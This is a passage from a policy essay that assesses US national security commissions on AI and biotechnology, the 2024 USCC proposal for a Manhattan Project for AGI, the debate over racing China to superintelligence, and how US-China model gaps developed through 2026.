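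The chip industry wanted the money, and the pandemic had given it an example that voters could understand. Schmidt and Work mentioned that a chip shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. They added a strategic argument, which was true and easy to check, that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

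The commission probably helped to turn an industry subsidy into a matter of national security, which made it easier for Republicans to vote for. But it is hard to find anything in the law that would be missing without the commission. Even the tax credit was lower than the 40% the commission had asked for. A tax law of July 2025 raised it to 35%, according to an update by ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank.

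The government went further than the commission on export controls. The final report asked for controls on chipmaking machines, coordinated with allies, and for a strategy to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the country needed as large a lead as possible. A few weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the machines to make them, before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar rules.

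The Trump administration had already cut off chips to the Chinese company Huawei, so the general idea was not new in 2021. If the commission had an effect here, it may have come through Jason Matheny, a commissioner who had worked on chip policy at Georgetown University and joined Biden's White House staff in 2021. His appointment doesn't prove that it did, because he could have brought the same views without having sat on the commission.

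### Secret meetings

The commission closed all its plenary and working meetings to the public for the first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, asked for the commission's records in 2019, got no answer and sued.

The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's documents, did not apply to the commission. Judge McFadden rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) because Congress had made the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and the act covers establishments in that branch. He wrote that the government was inviting him not to read the law literally, "like a stranger offering candy to a child" (quoted in EPIC, *VICTORY*, 2019).

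The remaining question was whether the commission also fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on outside advice to the government. The Freedom of Information Act lets citizens request papers that already exist, while the committee act requires a panel to announce its meetings beforehand, open them to the public, and publish its records without waiting for a request. The government argued that a body could not fall under both laws. On June 1, 2020, Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *EPIC v. AI Commission* that this one did, and Lawfare expected the public to learn much more about a secretive body as a result.

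The ruling came more than two months after the commission had sent Congress its first memo, with the draft legislation attached. The two sides settled in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports, and the commission shut down three months later.

The *Preface* to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence lists transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles. It cites five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released in response to requests, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but it omits the lawsuit. The figures are respectable, and some of the openness may have been voluntary, but EPIC (2021) had good reason to say that the courts forced the commission to hold public meetings.

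### Sellers as advisers

Several commissioners worked for companies that would profit if the government took their advice. The report called for shared cloud computing across the government and a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud services. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four large technology companies with people on the commission. The Pentagon had been trying to sign such a contract since before the commission existed, and few other companies could have done the work. Still, commissioners from these companies were unlikely to oppose more government spending on cloud computing.

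CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, without disclosing the investments publicly. A spokesperson said he had followed all the disclosure rules. The two accounts are compatible, since members of a federal panel may file their disclosures privately.

Defenders of the commission can reasonably reply that people who build AI know things that retired officials don't. They can add that lawmakers from both parties chose the members, and that members with no company to protect signed the same report. The commissioners also wrote that they worried only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and they proposed the research resource to help everyone else. This last defense is weaker than it looks, because a government that wants to share computing power mostly has to rent it from the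 same companies.

Other critics objected to the commission's recommendations. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomes the proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor, but criticizes the commission for not asking Congress to set binding limits on the government's use of AI. The commission had proposed a task force to study limits. It had also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest for now, but had asked the United States, Russia and China to pledge that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The Batch reported concerns that treating China as the adversary in an AI race would help bring on an arms race like the nuclear one. The commission replied that the race had already started.

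### The commission goes private

Most commissions' staffs disperse when the money runs out, but this one's stayed together. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that the team behind the report would continue with Schmidt's backing. It became the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Bajraktari ran. SCSP was named after the Special Studies Project, a Rockefeller project of the 1950s that Kissinger directed. That earlier project had also called for higher military spending, in January 1958, a few weeks after the Gaither leak.

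The Project continued much of the commission's work. It published reports, advised Congress and held large gatherings in Washington. An article in Fortune (2025), based on a few days there in June 2025, described official Washington as welcoming the big AI companies "with open arms".

SCSP has also formed its own commissions, including one on fusion energy co-chaired by Senator Maria Cantwell. That commission warned that China had invested at least $6.5 billion and perhaps more than $10 billion in fusion while American government funding stagnated, and it asked for a national strategy, according to SCSP's *Bipartisan Commission Releases Final Report, Urges Bold National Strategy*.

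Such a body closely resembles a congressional commission, but no statute sets its question or determines its membership, and it has no closing date. The openness laws that EPIC used don't apply to it. Unlike a temporary commission, it can keep pressing for the same recommendations year after year. Whether that is a benefit depends on how good the recommendations are and how comfortable one is with a billionaire paying for the follow-up.

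### The same design for biotechnology

Congress copied the model in December 2021, when the defense act for 2022 created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The AI commission had listed biotechnology among the technologies in which the country had to lead. A House panel, the Future of Defense Task Force (2023), also listed the new commission among its own proposals that had become law, so the AI commission shares the credit.

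Lawmakers set up the biotechnology commission differently from the AI commission in two ways. First, they gave themselves seats. Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* lists four sitting legislators, split by party, and seven outside experts. The chair was Todd Young, one of the senators Bajraktari had thanked. Second, they placed the commission in the legislative branch, as the statute in the U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) shows. The two laws EPIC had invoked generally apply to the executive branch, so a similar lawsuit would probably fail. However, many congressional commissions sit in the legislative branch, and nothing shows that Congress had the EPIC case in mind.

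The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* on April 8, 2025. Its table of contents outlines the argument, with headings on how the United States is "Falling Behind in Key Areas" and must "Win the Biotechnology Race". According to BioCentury's summary, the report warned that the United States would lose its leading position to China within three years unless the government acted urgently, a much shorter deadline than the AI commission's. Fierce Biotech quoted a milder warning, that the sector was "dangerously close to falling behind China". Three years is short enough to check the forecast, but this one too depends on the government failing to act, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

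The commission's members finished writing before the second Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research grants to universities, cut back the National Institutes of Health and pushed out about a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. They had not foreseen these cuts. If China does pull ahead by 2028, it will be hard to tell how much of its lead came from Chinese progress and how much from the American cuts.

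The commission described its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". To speed up innovation, it wanted $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private capital. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that more than $1 billion of this would go through the Pentagon, for products such as shelf-stable blood for the wounded, engine lubricants and stronger explosives. Young hoped to get the first of the money into the defense act for 2026. He also introduced a bill for a national biotechnology initiative, much as the AI commission had supplied draft legislation.

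Congress acted faster on the commission's proposals to slow China down. The defense act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricted federal agencies from buying from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern, a rule aimed largely at Chinese firms. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to do this in January 2024, more than a year before the commission reported. A defense authorization act sets policy and spending limits but does not provide money, so Young would have had to get the $15 billion from the appropriations committees.

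## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AI

Unlike the temporary AI and biotechnology commissions, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has no closing date. In November 2024 it made a bolder request than either of those commissions had, asking Congress for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work.

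### A commission that reports every year

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, as it was normalizing trade with China before the country joined the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, said in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers approved the trade measures but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch.

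Under the law reprinted in the USCC's *Charter*, the commission has twelve members. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and the Senate each appoint three, so each party normally holds six seats. Members serve renewable terms of about two years and choose their own chair. Their annual report is due by December 1, in public and classified versions. Since 2005 the USCC has also been subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the openness law that EPIC had to go to court to apply to the AI commission.

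The USCC's assignment is to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for American security. The law lists weapons proliferation, currency policy and the safety of imported food, among other subjects. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers topics from undersea competition to Latin America, and AI is one of many. With a mandate this broad, few members or staff could be specialists in AI.

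Leland Miller, a commissioner who runs a company that surveys the Chinese economy, told ChinaTalk that staff often stop commissioners from making claims the evidence won't support. That is a good practice, and it makes the commission's best-known recommendation, a Manhattan Project for AI, harder to explain.

### The first recommendation

All twelve members voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which went to Congress on November 19, 2024. They made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first on that list asked Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two specific steps followed:

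- Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the money to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others".
- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

Congress normally provides money one year at a time. Multiyear contracts make a company more willing to build a data center because it knows it will still have a customer when the center opens. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that a DX rating marks a program as having the highest national priority. Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before their other orders.

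The rating might accomplish less than it seems to. A Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and an American priority rating would not by itself bind a factory in Taiwan. It could help with goods that American suppliers control, such as electrical equipment. But "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could mean almost anything from chips to power plants, and a top rating helps each item less as more items receive it.

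The commission did not specify a budget, a lead agency or a deadline for the project, and it did not mention safety. By contrast, the Gaither panel had produced a budget for each of five years, and the AI commission had supplied draft legislation. When Axios asked what the AGI project would involve, Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

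Axios also asked how the commission had considered the danger that people might lose control of such a system. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He did not explain how the owner of AGI would control it. Edmon Begoli, founding director of a center for AI security at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the original Manhattan Project, worried about a system that is "so good at doing what it does" that it can hurt people because its goals are slightly wrong, according to The Washington Times (2024).

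It isn't clear that the whole commission cared much about the idea. Kuiken told Axios that he was the one who proposed it to his colleagues. At the launch, the chairman, Robin Cleveland, talked about unsafe toys, fentanyl and export controls. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) mentions AI once, in a list of technologies, and never mentions AGI. This is only weak evidence, because she was covering the economic half of the report and left security to the vice chair. The unanimous vote on the 32 recommendations shows only that no commissioner objected strongly enough to vote against all of them, not that all twelve had decided the country needs a Manhattan Project.

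### What the commission knew about Chinese AI

The report's chapter on technology, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has a long section on AI, and much of it is reassuring. The commission wrote that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips, total computing power and cloud services. Some of its figures were:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
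| World cloud market, three largest companies | 67% | About 8% |
| Large language models, September 2023 | 50% of the world total | 40% |
| Where the top 2% of AI researchers worked, 2019 | 65% | Under 3% |
| Where the top 2% of AI researchers worked, 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| Citations of AI research papers | 13.3 million | 8.8 million |

The commission cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. It judged that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in high-end AI chips, at least with current technology. Chinese and American engineers had told the New York Times that China was at least a year behind in AI models, and the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had said at least two years.

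On the other hand, China's share of the best researchers had risen at least fourfold in three years. By June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so this was consistent with a lag of a little over a year. By one estimate, the Chinese government had also put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

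But the commission also described how Beijing's own policies were holding it back. Regulators required companies to test their chatbots on at least 20,000 questions and to submit a list of at least 5,000 that the chatbots would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A Georgetown University study found that most of the state's investment funds for favored industries fell short of their goals.

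This evidence gives a fair picture of a rival that is behind and catching up. The commission deserves credit for publishing it, because panels that want a mobilization often leave out reassuring evidence. It supports keeping a lead, and perhaps spending more to do so, but it doesn't obviously support a crash program. The commission never explained how it got from this evidence to that recommendation.

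### Was China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, supplied the missing premise on the day the report came out, when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). This is a much stronger claim about China's intentions than saying that it wants to lead the world in AI. A government can want the world's biggest AI industry without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

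A freelance journalist searched the almost 800-page report for evidence that China was trying to build AGI. He found none, and the report's few mentions of AGI were all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Testimony from CSET, the Georgetown research center, shows that Helberg had co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, so he would have been present if a witness there had offered good evidence of a Chinese AGI program.

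The best public evidence of Beijing's aims was still the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, which the commission discusses. Two months before the plan, a Google program had defeated China's top Go player, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". The plan looks like industrial policy, since it aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $140 billion at the 2024 exchange rate.

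The journalist also found mistakes that anyone who followed the field would have caught. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It makes the meaningless claim that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text". It also defines AGI inconsistently, first as a system that at least equals people in every kind of mental work and then as one that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched human abilities would meet the first part of the definition but not the second.

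Some readers replied that someone can garble the name of a chatbot and still be right that AGI would change everything. They added that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Beijing privately intended in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations. Both replies have some merit. The errors are a reason to doubt that any AI specialist read the draft, but they don't show that the recommendation is wrong.

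The journalist answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself evidence. He was right up to a point. As with the submarine detector that worried Team B, finding nothing means more when the search was likely to succeed. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that, even after years of reading secret intelligence, he was amazed at how much the staff could find in open sources, which makes the lack of evidence more significant. But a secret program might not show up in open sources. The commissioners also had classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published.

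Some Chinese companies said they were aiming for AGI, including DeepSeek, a start-up that had grown out of a hedge fund. Several American companies said the same. These statements do not show that either country's government had made AGI a national project.

### Being first

Kuiken made a different argument, which does not depend on China racing. At a hearing on the report, he said that being first was critical because the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got there first, The Washington Times reported.

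The whole case for a race depends on the word "perpetual." The United States was first to the atomic bomb and had it to itself for four years. For AGI to be different, the first country to get it would have to use its lead to keep everyone else from catching up, perhaps with a system that can improve itself faster than rivals can copy it. This could happen, but people who have thought hard about it disagree over how likely it is, and the commission didn't argue for it in the recommendation.

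In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model much closer to the leading American models than most people had expected. Axios asked whether the release had made the commissioners feel more urgency. Kuiken said he had already told his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

DeepSeek partly bore this out, since the estimate that China was a year or two behind now looked too optimistic. The Rumsfeld Commission was also right about surprises but wrong about dates. A rule of always expecting a surprise has no natural limit. Anyone who follows it will discount evidence that China is behind and believe evidence that China is ahead, which is Kaufmann's double standard. A better use of the rule would be to take measures that are worth having whether or not the surprise comes, as the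 Gaither panel did when it wanted bomber crews on alert.

Some of the people making the argument stood to gain if the government followed their advice. Helberg was a venture capital investor and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. According to the USCC's *Commission Members*, by 2026 Kuiken was an adviser to Schmidt's think tank, SCSP, and sat on an advisory council of Anthropic, one of the companies that might receive contracts under the proposal. The week before the report, OpenAI had published a blueprint that asked for more government funding for AI. Its chief lobbyist was warning of a "compute gap", a phrase that recalled the missile gap, which had turned out not to exist.

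### The case for a state project

In June 2024, five months before the commission's report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the fullest argument for a government project, a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Copies of it could then do AI research around the clock, and years of progress might take months. He expected the result to be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and thought a country with a clear lead in it would have a decisive military advantage over everyone else.

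If that is right, Aschenbrenner argued, a private company cannot be in charge. His most convincing reason is security. The leading AI companies were protecting their methods about as well as an ordinary technology start-up, which cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. A model that cost billions of dollars to train is a file that a thief can copy. The argument holds even if China has no AGI program, because it could steal an American model.

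He also did not think a chief executive should control something that could overthrow governments, and he wanted it under the kind of legal chain of command that governs nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and spend time making the system safe. If two countries were nearly tied, both would be tempted to skip that work.

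Aschenbrenner imagined the government working with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he did not think it had to nationalize them. He expected some version of this arrangement by 2027 or 2028.

The commission's recommendation would have given the companies only long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. It did not address protecting the models from theft, who would command the system, or slowing down to make it safe, which were Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government project.

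One can also accept his point about security without wanting a project. Congress could require AI companies to meet strict security standards, with help from the intelligence agencies, and leave them as competing companies. Whether that would be enough depends mostly on how good Chinese spies are and how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper published shortly after the commission's report, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the two assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it a terrible idea. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally.

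A rival that believes it is about to become permanently helpless has a strong reason to attack first. A government in a hurry is more likely to build something it can't control. If the project succeeds, a few people will hold more power than any democracy has ever given anyone. Kuiken said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day, and most Americans would agree, but he was assuming that American democracy would survive the project.

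Their disagreement with the racers comes down to what kind of game the two countries are in. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 10, a race that both join at 3, and standing still while the rival races at 0. Everything then depends on what it is worth to race alone and win:

- If it is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, because 12 beats 10 and 3 beats 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is that both race and both get 3.
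- If it is worth only 8, because the winner risks a war or a machine it can't control, then racing still beats standing still against a rival that races. But a government that expects the rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This is a trust dilemma.

With the second set of numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, and that an agreement to control superintelligence is therefore both desirable and achievable.

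The numbers are invented, but the argument is vulnerable to changes in two of them. Someone who thinks control is a solvable engineering problem will put the value of winning well above 10. And even in a trust dilemma, 60% is a lot of trust to have in the Chinese government. Inspections of each other's data centers could raise that trust, but they would be hard to carry out. A public call for a Manhattan Project presumably lowers China's trust in the United States. Several people who thought in 2024 that Beijing had not yet decided whether to race worried about this. A Chinese official who read the commission's first recommendation would have had better evidence of an American race to AGI than the commission had of a Chinese one.

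### Schmidt's second opinion

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission, came out against the project in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. All three took China seriously as a rival.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes that rivals will not interfere, when a rival that sees the project as a threat to its survival will try to stop it. The rival could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that covertly ruin a training run, and in the extreme bomb the data centers, which are large, hot and hard to hide. Since the United States could do the same to China, the paper predicts a standoff in which neither country dares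 to make an open bid for dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and recommends that Washington accept it and make it more stable.

This was less of a reversal for Schmidt than it looks. He and his co-authors still wanted the United States to compete, in particular by making advanced AI chips at home and using AI in the armed forces, and to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists. The AI commission had asked for many of the same things in 2021. But the commission worried most that the country would fall behind, and by 2025 Schmidt thought that trying to get too far ahead was itself dangerous.

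The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the argument that a Manhattan Project for AI would invite sabotage. Mutual assured destruction worked, to the extent it did, because each side could count the other's missiles and knew what an attack looked like. Satellites can spot a data center, but it is very hard to tell from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Governments have not agreed on what kind of AI development would justify an attack, and one that guesses wrong might bomb an ordinary commercial data center. If progress comes more from better methods than from bigger data centers, there may be no obvious target. And if large training runs do invite sabotage, private companies' runs would too, so staying out of a Manhattan Project would offer only partial protection.

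The objection to the USCC's proposal still holds despite these problems. It depends only on the claim that a public, government-run race to AGI would make a hostile reaction more likely, and it is hard to see how it wouldn't.

### How well the comparison fits

The commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project fails first on the goal. In 1941 Compton's committee could estimate, within a wide range, how many kilograms of uranium-235 a bomb would need, and in 1945 a test could show whether the bomb worked. Nobody has a similar calculation for AGI, and the commission's own definition gives two different end points, so a project manager couldn't tell Congress when the work was done.

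Companies can also sell AI systems that fall short of AGI, whereas an unfinished bomb is useless. No company in 1942 could have made money from uranium-235, so the government had to pay for the work itself. By 2024, the commission reported, OpenAI, Google and Meta were each assembling tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. They were using private money, and they employed many of the best researchers. To gather those researchers in one place, as the Army did at Los Alamos, a government would have to recruit them from companies that pay far more than the civil service does.

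The Manhattan Project analogy probably fits the rivalry with China more closely than the commission intended. In 1942 the Americans were racing a German bomb program that the German army had already stopped backing, and they knew almost nothing about it. The commission knew far more about China's capabilities, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. But it knew little more about China's intentions than Vannevar Bush had known about Germany's.

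Secrecy is the hardest part of the Manhattan Project to copy. Soviet spies got into the original even though it was secret, and the commission announced its project at a public event. The commission also complained that Chinese companies were building on American models whose weights anyone can download, so it knew how much of the technology had already left the country. A project that resembled the original would have to stop American AI companies from publishing and selling their best work, which would take away the revenue that pays for that work. The commission did not propose this, and the companies would have fought it.

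Kuiken defended the comparison by telling Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were both contracts with industry. Companies did do much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government owned the plant, the plutonium and the bombs. Under the commission's plan, companies that already owned the chips and the models would receive public money and priority to build a more powerful system, and the commission did not say who would own it.

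When Reuters asked Helberg for an example of a partnership between government and industry, he suggested faster permits for data centers, because a lack of electricity was limiting the training of large models. This is a sensible idea, and Congress could speed up permits without a Manhattan Project.

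## How the AI commissions' claims have fared, 2025 to 2026

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said China could overtake the United States in AI within about a decade if nothing changed. By December 2026, more than half of that time had passed and the best models were still American. Testers disagreed about the size of the lead, but most estimates were between four and eight months.

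### How far behind Chinese models are

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of 39 tests into a single index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Through the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. Rounded scores for a few models illustrate how the gap moved:

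| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI (US) | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | December 2024 | 143 |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 139 |
| o3 | OpenAI (US) | April 2025 | 147 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 145 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | November 2025 | 154 |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 145 |

R1 beat o1-mini, released four months earlier, but not o1, released only five weeks earlier. The gap was still much smaller than the one or two years that the experts cited by the USCC in 2024 had assumed.

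China did less well in the rest of 2025. Its best score barely moved after July, while Google pulled about nine points ahead. In December DeepSeek's newest model still scored below o3, which was then almost eight months old. Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, too small to explain the nine-point gap. Luong (2026), a USCC staff analyst, wrote in *Two Loops* that the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025, which fits January better than December.

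The estimates varied more widely in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months after January. Most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, found that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine tests, two of them with questions hidden from outsiders. Companies can tune a model to do well on public tests, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch's average also follows whichever open model is best at the time, while CAISI's estimate covers one company's model.

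British government testers looked only at hacking skills. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests, recent Chinese open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that require a long series of steps.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that the average gap in 2026 was 8 points and that the leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress. For the gap to equal four months, they would have to be gaining about 24 points a year. If they did speed up that much, Chinese models could have stayed the same distance behind in ability and still seemed to be catching up when the lag was measured in months.

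Percentages are even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research service Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure from six months earlier was lower.

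The three figures measure different things, and none is easy to interpret. Suppose an American model solves 90 of 100 problems and a Chinese model solves 87. The Chinese score is about 3% lower, but the Chinese model fails 30% more often. On a harder test, the American model might solve 40 and the Chinese model 20.

The strongest evidence for near parity came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that a day later K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's top model on 12 and OpenAI's on 19. CAISI was more cautious about K3's hacking ability because it could base its estimate on only one benchmark, with 41 tasks.

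By late November some observers expected the gap to widen again. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

China was much further behind in computing power. Luong estimated that the largest American training run disclosed in 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. The USCC wrote in its 2026 report that the gap was "substantial", mostly because of the export controls (Stan, 2026, *US report*).

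Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" in 2021, which was an exaggeration then. By 2026 it was a fair description of Chinese models, if being half a year behind still counts as being a peer, but not of Chinese chips. The commission's forecast that China might overtake the United States runs until 2031, and the export controls, some of which the commission had asked for, will make it harder to judge.

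### What China is trying to build

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Sixteen months later, a member of the USCC's own staff described China's aim differently.

Part of the confusion may come from translation. Chinese officials use a term that is often translated into English as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Luong explains that in Chinese documents it means AI with broad abilities, not necessarily equal to a person's. She calls it "general AI" and links it to goals such as raising factory output. An American who read only the usual translation could easily mistake an industrial plan for an AGI program.

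Beijing's policies fit her reading. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+ Initiative" with targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. The government subsidizes companies that use AI models, and some provinces have offered cloud companies up to half off their electricity bills.

Luong thinks this could put China ahead even if its best models stay behind. She describes two loops. In the first, Chinese companies publish their models, other developers adapt them and share the results, and the next models improve. In the second, factories and robot makers use these cheap models, collect data that isn't on the internet, and use it to build better ones. Export controls do little to stop the second loop, because a small model that inspects parts on a production line doesn't need the best chips. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S.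 AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also worried that America's bet on the most advanced models was losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

The evidence for the first loop is good. By the end of 2025, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence for the second loop is thin. Luong's main example is a Guangdong factory that saves about $140,000 a year by inspecting its products with AI. She also notes that data centers in the provinces with cheap power were only 20 to 30% in use, and that a founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered". Meanwhile, Moonshot was pursuing size as well as efficiency, and its Kimi K3 was almost twice as large as DeepSeek's V4.

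A government determined to reach AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, keep the resulting models secret and spend heavily. China has spread its effort over many companies, most of which publish their models, and analysts expected its big cloud companies' spending to stay flat in 2026. But a country short of chips might do the same even if it were trying to reach AGI first. Luong herself leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or a way of coping with the export controls.

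Some evidence points the other way. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China accused Beijing of seeking "control of the full AI stack", from chips to finished products, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The USCC found that the Chinese army had tried hard to get Nvidia's best chips for military AI. But China could want its own chips or smarter weapons without a plan for AGI.

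On November 10 a USCC bulletin reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced models. A government that wanted mainly to spread its AI abroad would have little reason to do that. China might see its best models as too valuable to give away, which would be a step towards the race Helberg described. It might also want to use the restrictions as leverage in trade talks, as it has used its control of rare earth metals. The proposal is a reason to take the AGI claim somewhat more seriously than in 2024, but it is far from evidence of a state project to build AGI.

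### Ready by 2025

The AI commission had also set a deadline for its own government, giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 2025 to become "AI-ready".

In its 2025 report the USCC wrote that China was deploying robots and other autonomous systems at scale while the United States was "mired in pilot programs and bureaucratic delays". It urged the Pentagon to set up a task force to put such systems into service quickly. The USCC was arguing for action, and it was writing about robots and drones across the whole economy, but its recommendation is still evidence that the military was not AI-ready.

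In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million staff access to commercial chatbots. This met part of the commission's goal three weeks before the deadline. The commission had also wanted new ways of fighting built around AI, which is harder, and the country missed the deadline for that part.

### A mobilization without a Manhattan Project

Congress did not enact the AGI program that was the USCC's top recommendation in 2024. The defense act for 2026 required the Pentagon to form a committee to study very advanced AI, including AGI, and barred the department from using DeepSeek's products. The same act included more of what the biotechnology commission had recommended.

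President Trump borrowed the comparison in November 2025, when he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Energy Department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology.

The Genesis Mission was meant to speed up science, whereas the USCC had proposed a project to achieve AGI. The Energy Department was a natural place for the mission because it had inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. An executive order can redirect an agency's work but cannot provide new money, so the mission depended on what Congress appropriated. The Manhattan Project also started with little money, but two years later its spending had reached a level that only a wartime Congress would have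 allowed.

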